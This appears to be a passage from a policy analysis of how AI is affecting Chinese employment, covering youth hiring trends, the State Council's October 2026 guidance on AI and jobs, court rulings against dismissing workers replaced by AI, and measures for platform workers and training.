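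In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Li and Wang contrast such findings with the growth in Chinese job ads, but timing partly explains the difference, because the Chinese estimate ends in 2021, before ChatGPT. They leave open whether generative AI has reduced Chinese firms' demand for interns, graduates and junior office staff.

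There are signs that getting hired is becoming harder. Yu Hang and colleagues studied about 1.62 million records of applicants matched to jobs between January 2021 and July 2025. After ChatGPT's release, applicants' level of education fitted the job better in occupations exposed to AI than in others, partly because employers stated their needs more clearly and asked for more education and skill. This helps firms and well-qualified applicants, but other applicants may not get an interview. Chen and colleagues also found that employers' requirements rose from late 2023.

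Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job in June 2026 (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026). A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate that year (Matsenko, *China to use AI to help employ record 12.7 mln graduates*, 2026) and the economy was sluggish, so youth unemployment would probably have been high even without AI. Comparing unemployment among graduates in subjects exposed to AI, such as translation and accounting, with unemployment among nursing graduates would reveal more about AI's share of the problem than the overall rate does.

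### Employment policy

The government made AI's effect on jobs a national policy issue in 2026. In January the labour ministry promised a document on the subject (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*). In his annual work report in March, the premier promised better measures to promote employment and entrepreneurship as AI develops, which Huanqiu noted was a first for the report. Around the same time Ma Yide, a deputy in the national legislature, called for formal assessments of AI's effect on employment (*Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*, 2026).

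The promised document, *Adapting to AI and Building an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development* (2026), is another set of opinions, this time from the State Council's General Office. It came out on 23 October and contains 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The General Office wants firms to use AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. It calls for caution about how widely and quickly firms apply AI in labour-intensive industries, which include many service businesses, such as restaurants and home-help agencies.

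The opinions also encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them find other work. Several months' notice would let a customer service agent train or apply for jobs while still earning a wage. But the buffer is voluntary and has no minimum length. Companies that already treat their staff well and state-owned companies that want to please officials are the most likely to offer it.

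The opinions include a limited form of Ma's idea. Officials are to assess the employment risk when they review AI projects that concern market access and could cause heavy job losses. Whether they assess other projects depends on local circumstances, so an insurer that buys an AI agent to process claims may face no assessment. The opinions do not specify how many jobs must be at risk before officials refuse or delay a project.

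The caution conflicts with other instructions. The same opinions call for the AI Plus programme to go further, and MIIT is asking regions to buy more agents. A local official with a target for AI providers but none for jobs saved from automation will probably focus more on the providers. MIIT seems to see less of a conflict. According to Yicai, it presented its September plan for AI and software as good for employment because new businesses such as agent software would add jobs.

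The plan for a special survey of AI's effect on employment may be more useful in the long run. The survey would track the spread of AI, the jobs it creates and replaces, and changes in skills. The General Office also wants AI risks included in the government's existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment. Those arrangements suit a sudden wave of layoffs better than a slow decline in hiring, because a hiring decline produces no redundancy notices for officials to count.

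### Court rulings on dismissals

Chinese judges have so far protected workers replaced by AI more firmly than the policy documents do. In November 2022, a Hangzhou tech company hired a worker surnamed Zhou at 25,000 yuan a month to check the output of AI models. When AI took over the work, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. An arbitration panel, a district court and the city's intermediate court all found the dismissal unlawful, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

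The case depended on a clause in the Labour Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The intermediate court held that this usually means something like a merger or relocation, and that the company had not shown the contract had become impossible to perform. It also found the company's offer of a 40% pay cut unreasonable. A Beijing arbitration panel had reasoned similarly in a case published in December 2025, in which a company replaced a map data collector. The panel found that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not pass the risk to its employee.

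In June 2026 a Guangzhou court published a third case, about a graphic designer surnamed Wei. Michigan Public reports that the company had already paid 41,000 yuan in severance and had to pay another 35,000. The judge added that employers should offer other work or training before they end a contract.

Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them With AI* (2026) called the Hangzhou decision a significant precedent. The decision may have considerable influence, since courts publish such cases to guide others, but judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. Employers can still lawfully agree terms with the worker or dismiss people for misconduct or incompetence, according to the website Global Neighbours. The Hangzhou court, as quoted by Fortune (2026), noted that the company had not cited downsizing or operating difficulties, so a business that was losing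 money might have had a better case.

Compensation is the main remedy in these disputes, and it may not deter a firm for long. Zhou's employer first offered about twelve and a half months' wages. If AI can do such a job cheaply, the employer recovers that amount in little more than a year. The extra compensation lengthens that period but probably does not reverse the decision to replace the worker.

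Enforcement is another weakness. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Michigan Public that Chinese labour law is in some respects more protective than German law. But Eli Friedman of Cornell University said the state lacked the capacity to enforce it rigorously and had little interest in doing so. Zhou won after three rounds of proceedings, but a clerk with less money and a smaller claim may settle for whatever the company offers.

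The rulings protect people who already have a contract. A company can still leave a post empty when someone resigns, let a fixed-term contract expire or hire fewer graduates. Stronger protection against dismissal could even encourage this, because every new permanent employee becomes more expensive to replace with AI later. Protecting current employees could then make it harder for young people to get a first job. This is a reason to keep the rulings and also support hiring and training, because without the rulings workers like Zhou would bear most of the harm from a change that mainly benefits their employers.

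### Platform workers and training

Many couriers and drivers find work through platforms without an ordinary employment contract, so the dismissal rulings give them little protection. In January the labour ministry was planning separate rules on their basic rights, according to Huanqiu. The October opinions encourage them to join the pension scheme for urban employees and call for wider trials of insurance against injuries at work.

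Both measures address real risks, but neither replaces a courier's income if a driverless van takes over the route. The opinions promise prompt unemployment benefits to insured people, which leaves out many platform workers. A courier who has to pay the whole pension contribution may prefer to keep the money, particularly in months with few orders.

Training is the government's broadest response. According to another Huanqiu commentary, the government subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025 and aimed for over 10 million in 2026. The labour ministry's programmes for 2026 include one in AI skills and one that prepares rural migrants for care work. The care programme comes closest to what the official case requires, because it could help a former courier qualify for a job that AI cannot easily do.

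Counting training places does not show whether trainees found work. The ministry could follow trainees for two years and publish how many were employed, in what occupation and at what wage. If most people who trained as carers had left care work by then, low pay would be a likely reason, and more courses would not fix that.
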